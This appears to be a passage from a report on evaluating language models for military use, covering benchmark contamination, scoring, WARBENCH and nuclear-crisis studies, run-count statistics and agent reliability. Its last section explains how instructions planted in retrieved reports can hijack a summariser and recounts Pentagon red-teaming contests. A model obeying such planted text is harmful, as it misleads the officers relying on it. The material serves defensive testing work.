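A vendor's assurance that it never trained on a test is not enough, because the vendor may have unknowingly trained on copies or paraphrases from the web. O'Brien proposes that evaluators write their own test cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also moving towards private data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on "exclusive data" in selected areas.

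Private test cases don't stay private if testers send them to a vendor's servers, so the model has to run on a network the government controls. Military testers have an advantage over others because they can draw on classified reports, which should never have been on the public internet and so are unlikely to be in the model's training data. The risk is even lower for reports written after the vendor finished training the model.

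### Scoring free text

When the answer is a number, such as a count of lorries, software can compare it with a stored reference answer at almost no cost and score it the same way every time. This works poorly for summaries, because a comparison of wording marks down a good summary that uses different words and may pass one that matches the reference except for a missing "not". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by reducing every answer to a letter, but they only test whether the model can recognise the right answer, and a watch officer needs it to write one.

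A checklist allows more varied answers. Experts decide beforehand which points a good answer must contain and which errors it must avoid, and the scorer checks each answer against the list. For WARBENCH, three military lawyers turned principles such as proportionality (weighing expected harm to civilians against military advantage) into checklist items. Checking the facts and annotating took three to five hours per scenario, or 408 to 680 hours for all 136. A checklist also covers only what its writers thought of. Unless it includes an item for invented facts, a summary could satisfy every item and still describe a brigade that doesn't exist.

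O'Brien prefers a jury of subject experts for scoring summaries and other tasks that need judgement. She points to two published studies of how AI tools handle news, one by the BBC and one in the Columbia Journalism Review, whose questionnaires testers could reuse with little change. Using a jury is labour-intensive, however. If testers ask 200 questions ten times each, and three experts each spend five minutes on every summary, the scoring takes 500 hours of expert time.

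Experts also disagree with one another. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) had several reviewers independently answer a subset of the questions in *ARMOR 2025*, a multiple-choice benchmark on the rules of war, and removed the questions on which the reviewers disagreed. They don't report how often that happened. Removing disputed questions makes the scores cleaner, but it also removes the points of law on which a commander would most want help.

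The cheapest way to score long text in bulk is to have a second model grade it. In WARBENCH, nine models responded to the same 136 scenarios under eight kinds of degraded information, producing 9,792 answers in addition to the basic test, far more than a small panel could read. Li and colleagues compared five grading models with human experts on 27 scenarios. Graders that used the lawyers' checklists matched the experts' verdict 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% for graders that made the legal judgement without them.

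They also report that graders with checklists wrongly marked only 6.2% of lawful answers as unlawful, compared with 20.0% for graders without them. They don't discuss the opposite error, passing violations as lawful, which is probably worse for a military tester. Its rate can be worked out from the published percentages, which fit a sample of 13 lawful answers and 14 unlawful ones. If that was the sample, the five graders with checklists made 15 mistakes between them, 11 of which were missed violations. Graders would have missed 16% of violations with checklists and 37% without.

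Grading errors also shrink the differences between models. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are lawful, and the grader passes a share $s$ of lawful answers and a share $f$ of unlawful ones. The pass rate in the report will be

$$ps + (1-p)f$$

so any real gap between two models shrinks by a factor of $s - f$. With the checklists, $s$ is about 0.94 and $f$ about 0.16. Two models that obey the law in 95% and 30% of answers, a gap of 65 points, would appear 51 points apart. Without checklists they would appear 28 points apart. If testers knew $s$ and $f$ exactly they could undo the effect, but 27 cases are too few for that, and the error rates may differ from one model's answers to another's. O'Brien makes the general point that such a score depends on both the system and the judge being right, and she calls the uncertainty an open research problem.

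Model graders have biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. In WARBENCH, the three final graders (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine models under test, which is a kind of conflict of interest. Taking the majority verdict of three graders removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share. A test agency could have models grade every answer and experts re-mark a random sample, which would at least show how large $s$ and $f$ are for its own task.

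### Reporting scores by condition

WARBENCH shows that an average score can hide large differences between conditions. Li and colleagues scored the tactical quality of each plan out of ten, with up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces and up to two each for timing and protecting one's own troops. They then divided the total by ten. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84. The table gives its scores and those of two other models under four conditions, with the number of scenarios in brackets.

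| Model | Open or desert (18) | Urban (28) | Forces roughly equal (32) | One side over three times larger (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The desert score of DeepSeek's model would badly mislead a headquarters that plans to use the model in a city. If the headquarters also faces a much larger enemy, it needs the model's score in urban scenarios with such an enemy, and only some of the 28 urban scenarios include one. Breaking results down this way quickly leaves fewer test cases behind each score, which is one reason the number of runs matters so much.

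Benchmarks need to report refusals separately. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4% of the WARBENCH scenarios, and its compliance score of 88.5%, the second highest, appears to cover only the scenarios it answered. If every refusal counted as a failure, its score would drop to about 72% and it would come fifth. Neither figure is simply right, because an officer who gets a refusal has no help but hasn't been misled. Refusals also varied by region. The closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar. An overall refusal rate would therefore be of little use to a headquarters in the Middle East.

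### What three military benchmarks found

Few public benchmarks cover military work. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. About 2% concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks or biosecurity. ARMOR 2025, WARBENCH and a study of simulated crises are among the few that test models' decisions about using force.

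ARMOR 2025 has 519 questions, each with three options, drawn from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps teaching on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the source text, and people checked them. Johns and colleagues say they tested 21 models, though their results table lists 20. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 Mini and include versions of Claude Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions.

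The scores are close enough together to raise doubts about what the test can distinguish. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest of OpenAI's models in the table, scored 89.6%, and the much newer GPT-5 Mini scored slightly below GPT-4o. Some questions are also easy to guess. In one published example about expected civilian deaths, one wrong option forbids every attack that would kill a civilian, the other permits all of them, and the right answer is the only moderate one.

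A high ARMOR score shows that a model can pick the correct rule when somebody has already noticed that a rule applies and listed three candidates. It is much weaker evidence that the model will bring up the rule unprompted. DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8% on ARMOR, but its successor V3.2 complied with the law in only 82.2% of cases in WARBENCH, where models had to draft a plan. A Llama 4 model scored 94.3% on ARMOR, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 75.6% on WARBENCH. Other differences between the tests may contribute to these gaps, but one would expect lower scores when models have to raise the rule themselves.

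The other models tested in WARBENCH were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and three small ones that can run on a laptop: Phi-3 Mini, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest compliance at 92.0% and Llama-3.2-3B the lowest at 31.0%. Models that failed to mention a legal constraint were also the ones that broke it, which suggests they mostly overlooked the law rather than considering and rejecting it. Making models write out their reasoning first raised compliance by 3.8 points on average.

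In further WARBENCH tests, Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to a quarter of its usual numerical precision to make it smaller and faster, and its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. If troops will carry a compressed model, testers therefore need to test that version. Contradictory reports also lowered scores more than missing ones did. Claude's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was removed, and to 0.48 when apparently credible sources contradicted 40% of it.

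A high WARBENCH score would show that a model can write a sensible and mostly lawful plan from a complete written description of a battle. In the field, descriptions are seldom complete, and an intelligence summariser has to deal with contradictions every night. The paper's dates also conflict with the release date of one model it tested. It places all the tests in January and February 2026, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, says GPT-5.4 Pro was released on 5 March.

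*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what models do over a longer crisis. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six invented nations for 14 turns. Each turn, every nation chose three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

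LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation. Each simulation had 252 actions, with six nations each taking three actions a turn for 14 turns, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. Expected harm also grew as the crisis went on, which a one-question test would not have shown. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value based on three historical attacks, and the average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

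Drinkall acknowledges that half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study did not compare the models with human players. Officers given the same menu might also have hit a power station or an airport. Still, a bad result is more informative than a good one. The menu openly labelled targets as a refugee camp or a civilian hospital, so a model that struck one had been told what it was. A model that avoided them all would have shown only that it avoids targets labelled this way, whereas in a real war someone first has to work out that the building is a hospital.

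The newest models in the three papers date from early 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better, but the papers include no results for them.

### The Pentagon's attempts to build its own tests

In February 2024 Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training and testing models, announced a one-year contract with CDAO to develop a way of testing language models for the military. The plan followed much the same steps as above. Military staff would write prompts and good answers, reviewers would check them over several rounds, and the results would form a held-out dataset for comparing models. One intended use was organising the findings of after-action reports, a task similar to the watch officer's.

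There appears to be no public account of how the models performed or whether CDAO still uses the datasets. CSIS, writing no earlier than September 2025, finds CDAO's test guidance detailed but says it lacks an active repository of benchmarks for military work. Scale AI's work may have remained classified, or it may have lapsed with the contract. Meanwhile, the company began selling the kind of system it had been hired to help test. Drinkall's list of contracts includes Defense LLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning in November 2024, and Thunderforge, a planning system it began building with Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025.

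The Pentagon has since gone back to industry for test tools through Mystic Depot, the call for an evaluation harness described in the previous section. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, issued the call. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) reports that, besides running and scoring tests, the harness must take in new models automatically and monitor them continuously. It must also work in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. That would let testers run private cases without showing them to a vendor.

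DIU also wants the harness to simulate failing networks, run hostile prompts automatically and let experts review answers. The harness has to treat every contractor's product the same way. It also has to assess new models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released", according to the announcement quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). Hegseth's 30-day deployment target requires testing at that pace.

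The benchmarks are probably harder to build than the harness, since software that runs test cases and stores the results is already sold commercially. ExecutiveGov reports that bidders must explain how they would identify the capabilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, write realistic scenarios, define scoring criteria and set baselines with open models. The benchmarks must also be hard to game, and bidders must plan how to maintain them as models and requirements change. If each scenario takes about as long as WARBENCH's, which took three to five hours, 1,000 scenarios would need 3,000 to 5,000 hours from experts with the right clearances.

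DIU often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, according to its *Open Solicitations*. Counted from the March deadline for Mystic Depot proposals, that timetable would have led to an award by about the end of June. No award appears to have been publicly announced by late October, although DIU may have signed a contract without publicity.

### Whether to rely on vendors' results

Until a harness of this kind is in use, the Pentagon will keep relying heavily on vendors' figures, a practice that War on the Rocks criticises. CSIS argues that without military benchmarks, companies can't prove the real-world value of their products "beyond marketing claims and demonstrations". The Federation of American Scientists says in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* that the Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.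 Both organisations advocate new benchmarking programs, and CSIS proposes to run one itself.

Vendors' benchmark results can mislead a military even when the vendors are honest. A vendor chooses which results to publish, and it can pick the prompts, settings and number of attempts that suit its model. The benchmark questions are often public and may be in the model's training data. They mostly concern commercial work such as coding, and a good coding score is weak evidence that a model can handle conflicting patrol reports.

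Still, it is reasonable to use vendors' published results. A vendor can test a model for months before release and has access to its internal workings, while government testers can't repeat all of that in 30 days. Testers can also use eight vendors' results to decide, with little effort, which two or three models deserve a full test. And when a vendor reports a serious fault in its own product, testers have little reason to doubt it.

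In radar testing, this kind of evidence already belongs to the developmental stage. O'Brien compares the benchmarks that companies and universities use to developmental testing and says they may help in operational tests case by case. By that reasoning, the Pentagon could use a vendor's figures to choose candidates, provided it reran a sample of the same tests on its own network. It would still need its own test cases to decide whether the watch officer can rely on the summariser, because the vendor has never seen the reports it summarises.

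## How many runs it takes to measure a system whose answers vary

Once testers have test cases and a scoring method for the watch officer's summariser, they have to decide how many times to run it. One good summary shows only that the system can produce one. They need many runs to find out how often it does, and the number rises steeply with the success rate the headquarters requires.

### Counting runs without a failure

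Suppose the headquarters wants an acceptable summary at least nine times in ten, the rate the radar had to meet. If the system's true success rate is $R$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $R^n$. Testers want that chance to be small for any system that falls short of the requirement. They choose the largest chance they will accept, $a$, set $R^n = a$ and solve for $n$:

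$$n = \frac{\ln(a)}{\ln(R)}$$

They round the result up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, $a$ is 0.05, so a system below the required rate would pass by luck at most one time in twenty. The table also shows how many runs the test needs if the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure. The last column assumes that three experts each spend five minutes on every summary, as in the previous section's example.

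| Required success rate | Runs with no failure | Runs if one failure is allowed | Expert hours to score the failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 7 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 75 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 749 |

Raising the required success rate from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the testing work by ten. A headquarters can realistically show that its summariser works 90% of the time, and probably 99%. Showing 99.9% with human scoring takes one expert more than four months of full-time work, and a vendor may release a new model before the expert finishes.

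The failure-free test can also reject good systems. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail no more than about once in 2,800 runs. Testers who want to avoid rejecting good systems therefore need a longer test that allows a few failures.

The formula works only if the runs are independent and represent the intended use. O'Brien warns testers to check that earlier prompts are not still in the model's context window (the text it processes when it answers), because one run could then affect the next. She also requires the runs to be interchangeable, which rules out mixing easy and hard tasks in uncontrolled proportions. If testers ask one question 299 times and get only good answers, they still learn very little about how the model will answer the officer's other questions.

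Test cases that share source material aren't fully independent either. Ten questions about the same night's reports may all fail because of one badly scanned document. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The uncertainty in the score was about three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages. A headquarters that asks ten questions about each of 30 nights has 300 results, but they may not give much more information than 30 independent results would.

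### New prompts or more repeats

Testers often want an estimate of the success rate instead of a pass or fail, and they have to divide their budget between writing new prompts and repeating old ones. Suppose they run $m$ prompts $k$ times each. The variance of the average score, a measure of how far it is likely to be from the true rate, is

$$V = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

Here $B$ measures how much the success rate differs from one prompt to another, and $W$ measures how much the result varies when testers repeat the same prompt. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, then $B$ is the variance of the $p_i$ and $W$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Adding new prompts reduces both terms, but repeating the same prompts reduces only the $W$ term.

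A summariser that always succeeds on half of the prompts and 60% of the time on the other half has an average score of 80%. Each prompt's success rate is 0.2 away from that average, so $B = 0.2^2 = 0.04$. $W$ is the average of 0 for the reliable prompts and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the others, so $W = 0.12$. The standard error is the square root of $V$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

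| Design | Total runs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once each | 100 | 0.040 | 72% to 88% |
| 100 prompts, ten times each | 1,000 | 0.023 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 | 0.013 | 78% to 82% |

The last two designs use the same number of runs, but the one with more prompts is nearly twice as precise. Repeating the 100 prompts more times could never bring the standard error below 0.020. An analyst can also easily misreport the middle design by treating its 1,000 runs as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.013 instead of the correct 0.023.

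Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two versions of each prompt and five runs of each version. About 80% of the problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five, so there was little variation for repeats to average out. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart. These percentages won't apply to every task, because the models ran at a temperature of only 0.3 and the summariser in the example varies far more between repeats.

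*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result on a general-knowledge test. Using the budget for three repeats of each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding more questions first and then different wordings.

Repeats are still worth paying for in several cases. If new prompts are expensive, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats as

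$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

where $c_p$ is the cost of a new prompt and $c_r$ the cost of one run, to which a military tester should add the scoring. A WARBENCH scenario took about four hours of expert time, and scoring a summary takes 15 minutes, so the cost ratio is 16. In the example above $W/B$ is 3, so testers should run each scenario about seven times. At the median ratio for the programming problems, 0.34, they should run it two or three times.

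A headquarters may also care about a fixed list of prompts, such as the 20 standard questions its officers ask every morning. Testers then don't need to estimate performance on a wider population of prompts, so $B$ drops out of the error and only repeats add precision. Repeats are also necessary when consistency is itself a requirement, or when one prompt is so important that it needs its own failure-free test. Testers also can't estimate $W$ from one run per prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per prompt to decide whether more repeats are worthwhile.

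Lowering the temperature to make $W$ disappear doesn't help. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $B$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer. It therefore always gets the same half of the questions right, so $W$ falls to zero and $B$ rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, but repeats can no longer reduce it.

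### How often models agree with themselves in a crisis

Models' military advice seems to vary much more between runs than their code does. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis. The study expanded the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was making the decision and adding sentences about the threat. Each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1, which gave 380,560 responses. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which now have successors.

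In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of these prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement was higher on arms control (65%) and on stopping other states' nuclear programmes (63%), where models had fewer options. It was 99% on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because the models nearly always said no.

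Five runs are too few to show how stable any one answer is. By the failure-free formula, five identical answers establish, with 95% confidence, only that the model gives that answer at least 55% of the time. If a model chose a nuclear option in one run out of ten, there would be a 59% chance of not seeing it in five runs. So the true share of prompts that can produce both kinds of answer is probably higher than 24%.

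The runs weren't quite identical, however, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time. They did this because models can favor a position in a list. In the escalation scenarios the models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time, so a general preference for one position explains little of the disagreement. The order could still have changed individual answers. The study also has no human baseline, and a panel of officers might well have disagreed on the same scenarios.

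Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came on prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. A tester who ran each prompt once could estimate DeepSeek's overall rate of nuclear answers reasonably well, but could not tell that running the same prompt again would often have changed the advice.

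In an earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested free-text advice, which is closer to what a staff officer would read. They gave five models a fictional US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait, collected 20 responses in each of 20 simulations, and scored how far every pair of responses differed in meaning. On their scale, identical text scores 0, swapping words for synonyms scores about 0.08, and changing the meaning while keeping the form scores about 0.37. All five models' responses varied from run to run by far more than rewording would explain.

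They also asked the same thing in different words at temperature zero. For most of the models, changing the wording caused more inconsistency than random sampling did at some temperatures. Those models are now old, so the effect sizes may differ in newer ones. The finding still supports using part of a test budget to try new wordings rather than only repeating one prompt.

### Agents that take many steps

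An agent can fail at any step of a long task. Suppose a planning agent must get 50 steps right and succeeds at each 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance of completing the task is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps, but treats this only as a baseline. Recovery from errors makes the real success rate higher. If the agent notices and repairs half its errors before they do harm, each step effectively succeeds 99.5% of the time and the whole task 78% of the time.

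Linked errors can move the figure in either direction, depending on how testers measured the 99%. Suppose they averaged it over complete runs, and the agent started one run in ten with an outdated map. It got 10% of its steps wrong in those runs and none wrong in the others. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but about 90% of runs contain no error.

The estimate is too high if testers measured each step separately, starting from a short and correct record. In a real task the record grows and may contain mistakes. If the success rate falls to 98% after the 25th step, the chance of getting all 50 right drops to 47%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of decline, reporting that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third. Part of that fall probably comes from runs that had already gone wrong, since the agents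 rarely recovered from a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise finds that agents seldom notice their first error, which suggests that the 78% above is optimistic for an agent that has to check itself.

Other results show the opposite. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent software requests. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did each one alone. Multiplying that rate over 20 segments predicts that it would complete 35% of the full chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from scoring, because the chain test checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. The rest seems to arise because a model that handles the early segments of a chain tends to handle the later ones too.

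The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. He has since concluded that the chance probably falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success rate against task length can't show this, because they mix easy and hard tasks. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a real fall in risk from one that appears only because the tasks differ in difficulty.

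A military tester therefore has to run the complete task many times, and the failure-free formula applies to complete tasks, not to individual steps. Showing 99% success on a 50-step planning task takes 299 runs of all 50 steps without a failure. Richard and colleagues recommend freezing the configuration during these runs to measure how much the agent's results vary before testing any change. They cite a finding that, for seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

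Comparing two agents can take even more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting an improvement of two percentage points on their 500 software repair tasks takes about nine runs of every task. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs of every task, or 18,000 attempts, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

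Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds and the chance that all of them do. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, but a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. The higher figure is useful to a programmer who can check the results and keep the best one, while a commander who will act on every plan needs the lower figure.

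### Ways to need fewer runs

Testers comparing models can save many runs by giving every model the same prompts and analysing the difference in scores on each prompt, as Miller recommends. Some prompts are hard for all models, and pairing the scores in this way removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of prompts would. The method assumes only that the models tend to score poorly on the same prompts.

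Designed experiments use each run to estimate several effects. Suppose testers want to measure the effects of seven yes-or-no factors, such as typing errors and jargon, each with a standard error of 0.04. With a success rate near 80%, they need about 200 runs with each factor present and 200 without. Changing one factor at a time takes 1,600 runs, 200 for the baseline and 200 for each factor. The 16-combination design in the previous section takes only 400, because each factor is present in half of the runs and absent from the other half. This saving depends on factors seldom combining in complicated ways.

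Combinatorial testing looks for faults that appear only when certain conditions occur together. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen test cases can include every pair of settings at least once. The method assumes that two factors are enough to trigger the fault and that the fault appears whenever they occur together. The second assumption doesn't hold for a language model. If a pair of conditions causes a failure only one time in ten, testers need 29 runs of that pair for a 95% chance of seeing it, so running all six cases that often takes 174 runs. Faults that need three conditions require a larger set of cases, and Richard and colleagues add that compact sets become harder to construct as agents gain tools and other abilities.

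Sequential testing lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War. Suppose testers want to accept a system that succeeds 99% of the time and reject one that succeeds 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. A fixed-length test needs about 181 runs and allows four failures. In a sequential test, a system with no failures passes after 72 runs, and each failure adds 39 to the number of successes it needs. A 99% system passes after about 110 runs on average, and a poor one usually fails sooner.

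In sequential testing, testers have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, and the system must not change during the test. Without a fixed rule, a program could restart its 29-run test after every failure, and a system that succeeds only 85% of the time would eventually succeed 29 times in a row and pass.

Bayesian methods let testers count earlier evidence towards the number of runs they need. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), research for the operational test office, describes work on combining data from contractors, developmental tests, live fire, simulation and operational tests. If testers start by treating every success rate as equally likely, they need 298 runs without a failure to be 95% sure that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time. If developmental testers have already recorded 400 such runs, and operational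 testers count each as half a run because the conditions were easier, the earlier runs count as 200 and the operational testers need 98 more without a failure.

The weight of one half is a judgement, and it largely determines how many runs are needed. With a weight of three quarters, the operational testers would need none. Earlier results may also come from a version of the model that the vendor has since replaced. Some buyers have no earlier data. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes an agency buying small drones with a built-in language model that steers them in response to text messages. The agency knows nothing about the model and gets one round of acceptance tests, so that round is its only source of evidence about reliability.

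Testers can also use software to choose where each further run will help most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used this method to divide a fixed total of 1,100 outputs between programming tasks and repeats. The median confidence interval was 30.6% narrower than with random sampling.

### Failures outside the listed conditions

These calculations apply only to the conditions from which testers drew the sample. Suppose 95% of the watch officer's real questions fall under conditions on the testers' list, and the summariser succeeds on 99% of those. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 94%, if it failed on every other question, to just over 99%, if it succeeded on all of them. More runs under the listed conditions would not narrow that range.

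Testers can estimate how much of the real work their list leaves out. If they take 299 questions at random from the headquarters' own records and the list covers every one, they can be 95% confident that it covers at least 99% of such questions. But the records describe past work, and in the first week of a war officers will ask about units, weapons and places that nobody asked about in peacetime. The share of questions outside the list could then rise just when errors matter most. An enemy who can plant text in the reports can also make any estimate from random samples unreliable, because he will look for the wording that makes the system fail and use it every time.

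## Adversarial testing and permission to run on military networks

An enemy trying to mislead the watch officer could plant text in the reports that the summariser reads, or break into the servers that run it. Militaries check for these two threats separately. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave, as an enemy might on purpose or a careless user by accident. Before a system receives its authority to operate, security staff check whether the servers, accounts and software around the model are secure enough for the network.

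A system can pass either step and fail the other. On well-protected servers, the summariser may still follow an instruction that somebody planted in a report. A model that ignores every such instruction may run on a server with a weak password, which lets an intruder copy all the reports. The two steps are easy to confuse because people call both "security testing". In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August after "months of security testing", a phrase that could cover either step.

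### Why a model may obey the text it retrieves

The summariser's software joins the headquarters' standing instructions, the watch officer's question and the retrieved reports into one text, which the model processes as a whole. Labels can mark where the reports begin, and training makes a model more likely to take them into account, but nothing guarantees that it will. A sentence in a report that reads like an order can therefore affect the summary much as an order from the officer would. When an attacker exploits this weakness in an AI agent, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it agent hijacking.

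In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with an older problem, in which badly written software lets a database run text from a web form as a command. Engineers solved that by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token. The NCSC warns that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated".

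Format checks don't solve the problem either. Software can reject a report that lacks a date or a sender, but the officer needs the body of the report, which is free text. Software can also check that a summary has the right headings and gives the number of lorries as a whole number, but in the convoy example from the third section, both the wrong answer of 22 and the correct answer of 11 would pass. Format checks are still useful for catching malformed output before another program acts on it.

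Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. A summariser that can only write a page can mislead an officer, but an agent with access to email could also send the reports to someone else. If engineers remove the email tool, no planted sentence can make the agent use it. Adversarial testers therefore need to give the model the tools and permissions it will have in service.

### CDAO's red-teaming exercises

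CDAO has reported on two crowdsourced exercises, in which many people look for faults in a model. The first ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in an open-source chatbot. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the organisers defined bias in legal terms, as a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. The software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest and scored the entries.

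*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, published by securingdev, is the winner's account of the contest. The first 35 researchers to produce five valid findings advanced to a final round. Contestants had to invent plausible military uses, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training. The winner, who submitted 150 findings, reports that the model favoured men for positions of authority and discriminated against pregnant women.

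He also found the judging inconsistent. Reviewers rejected some findings because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely", and rejected others without giving a reason. About a dozen changed from "Unresolved" to "Not Applicable" after he asked for their priority to be corrected. He had an interest in getting his findings accepted, but he also credits the organisers with attempting something new when there was no agreed way to classify or score findings.

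One of his tests shows how hard it can be to confirm a finding. The model chose the same three of five candidates ten times in a row, which would almost never happen with random picking. But a model can also repeat a choice because its temperature is low or because it tends to pick names near the top of a list. To show bias, a tester has to change only one attribute, such as the candidates' sex, and see whether the choice changes with it. He says he moved towards controlled tests like this as the contest went on.

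The second exercise, in autumn 2024, dealt with military medicine. Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that over 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts. They tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* adds that the participants were volunteers and used fictional cases instead of patients' records. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with CDAO and concealed which model was which.

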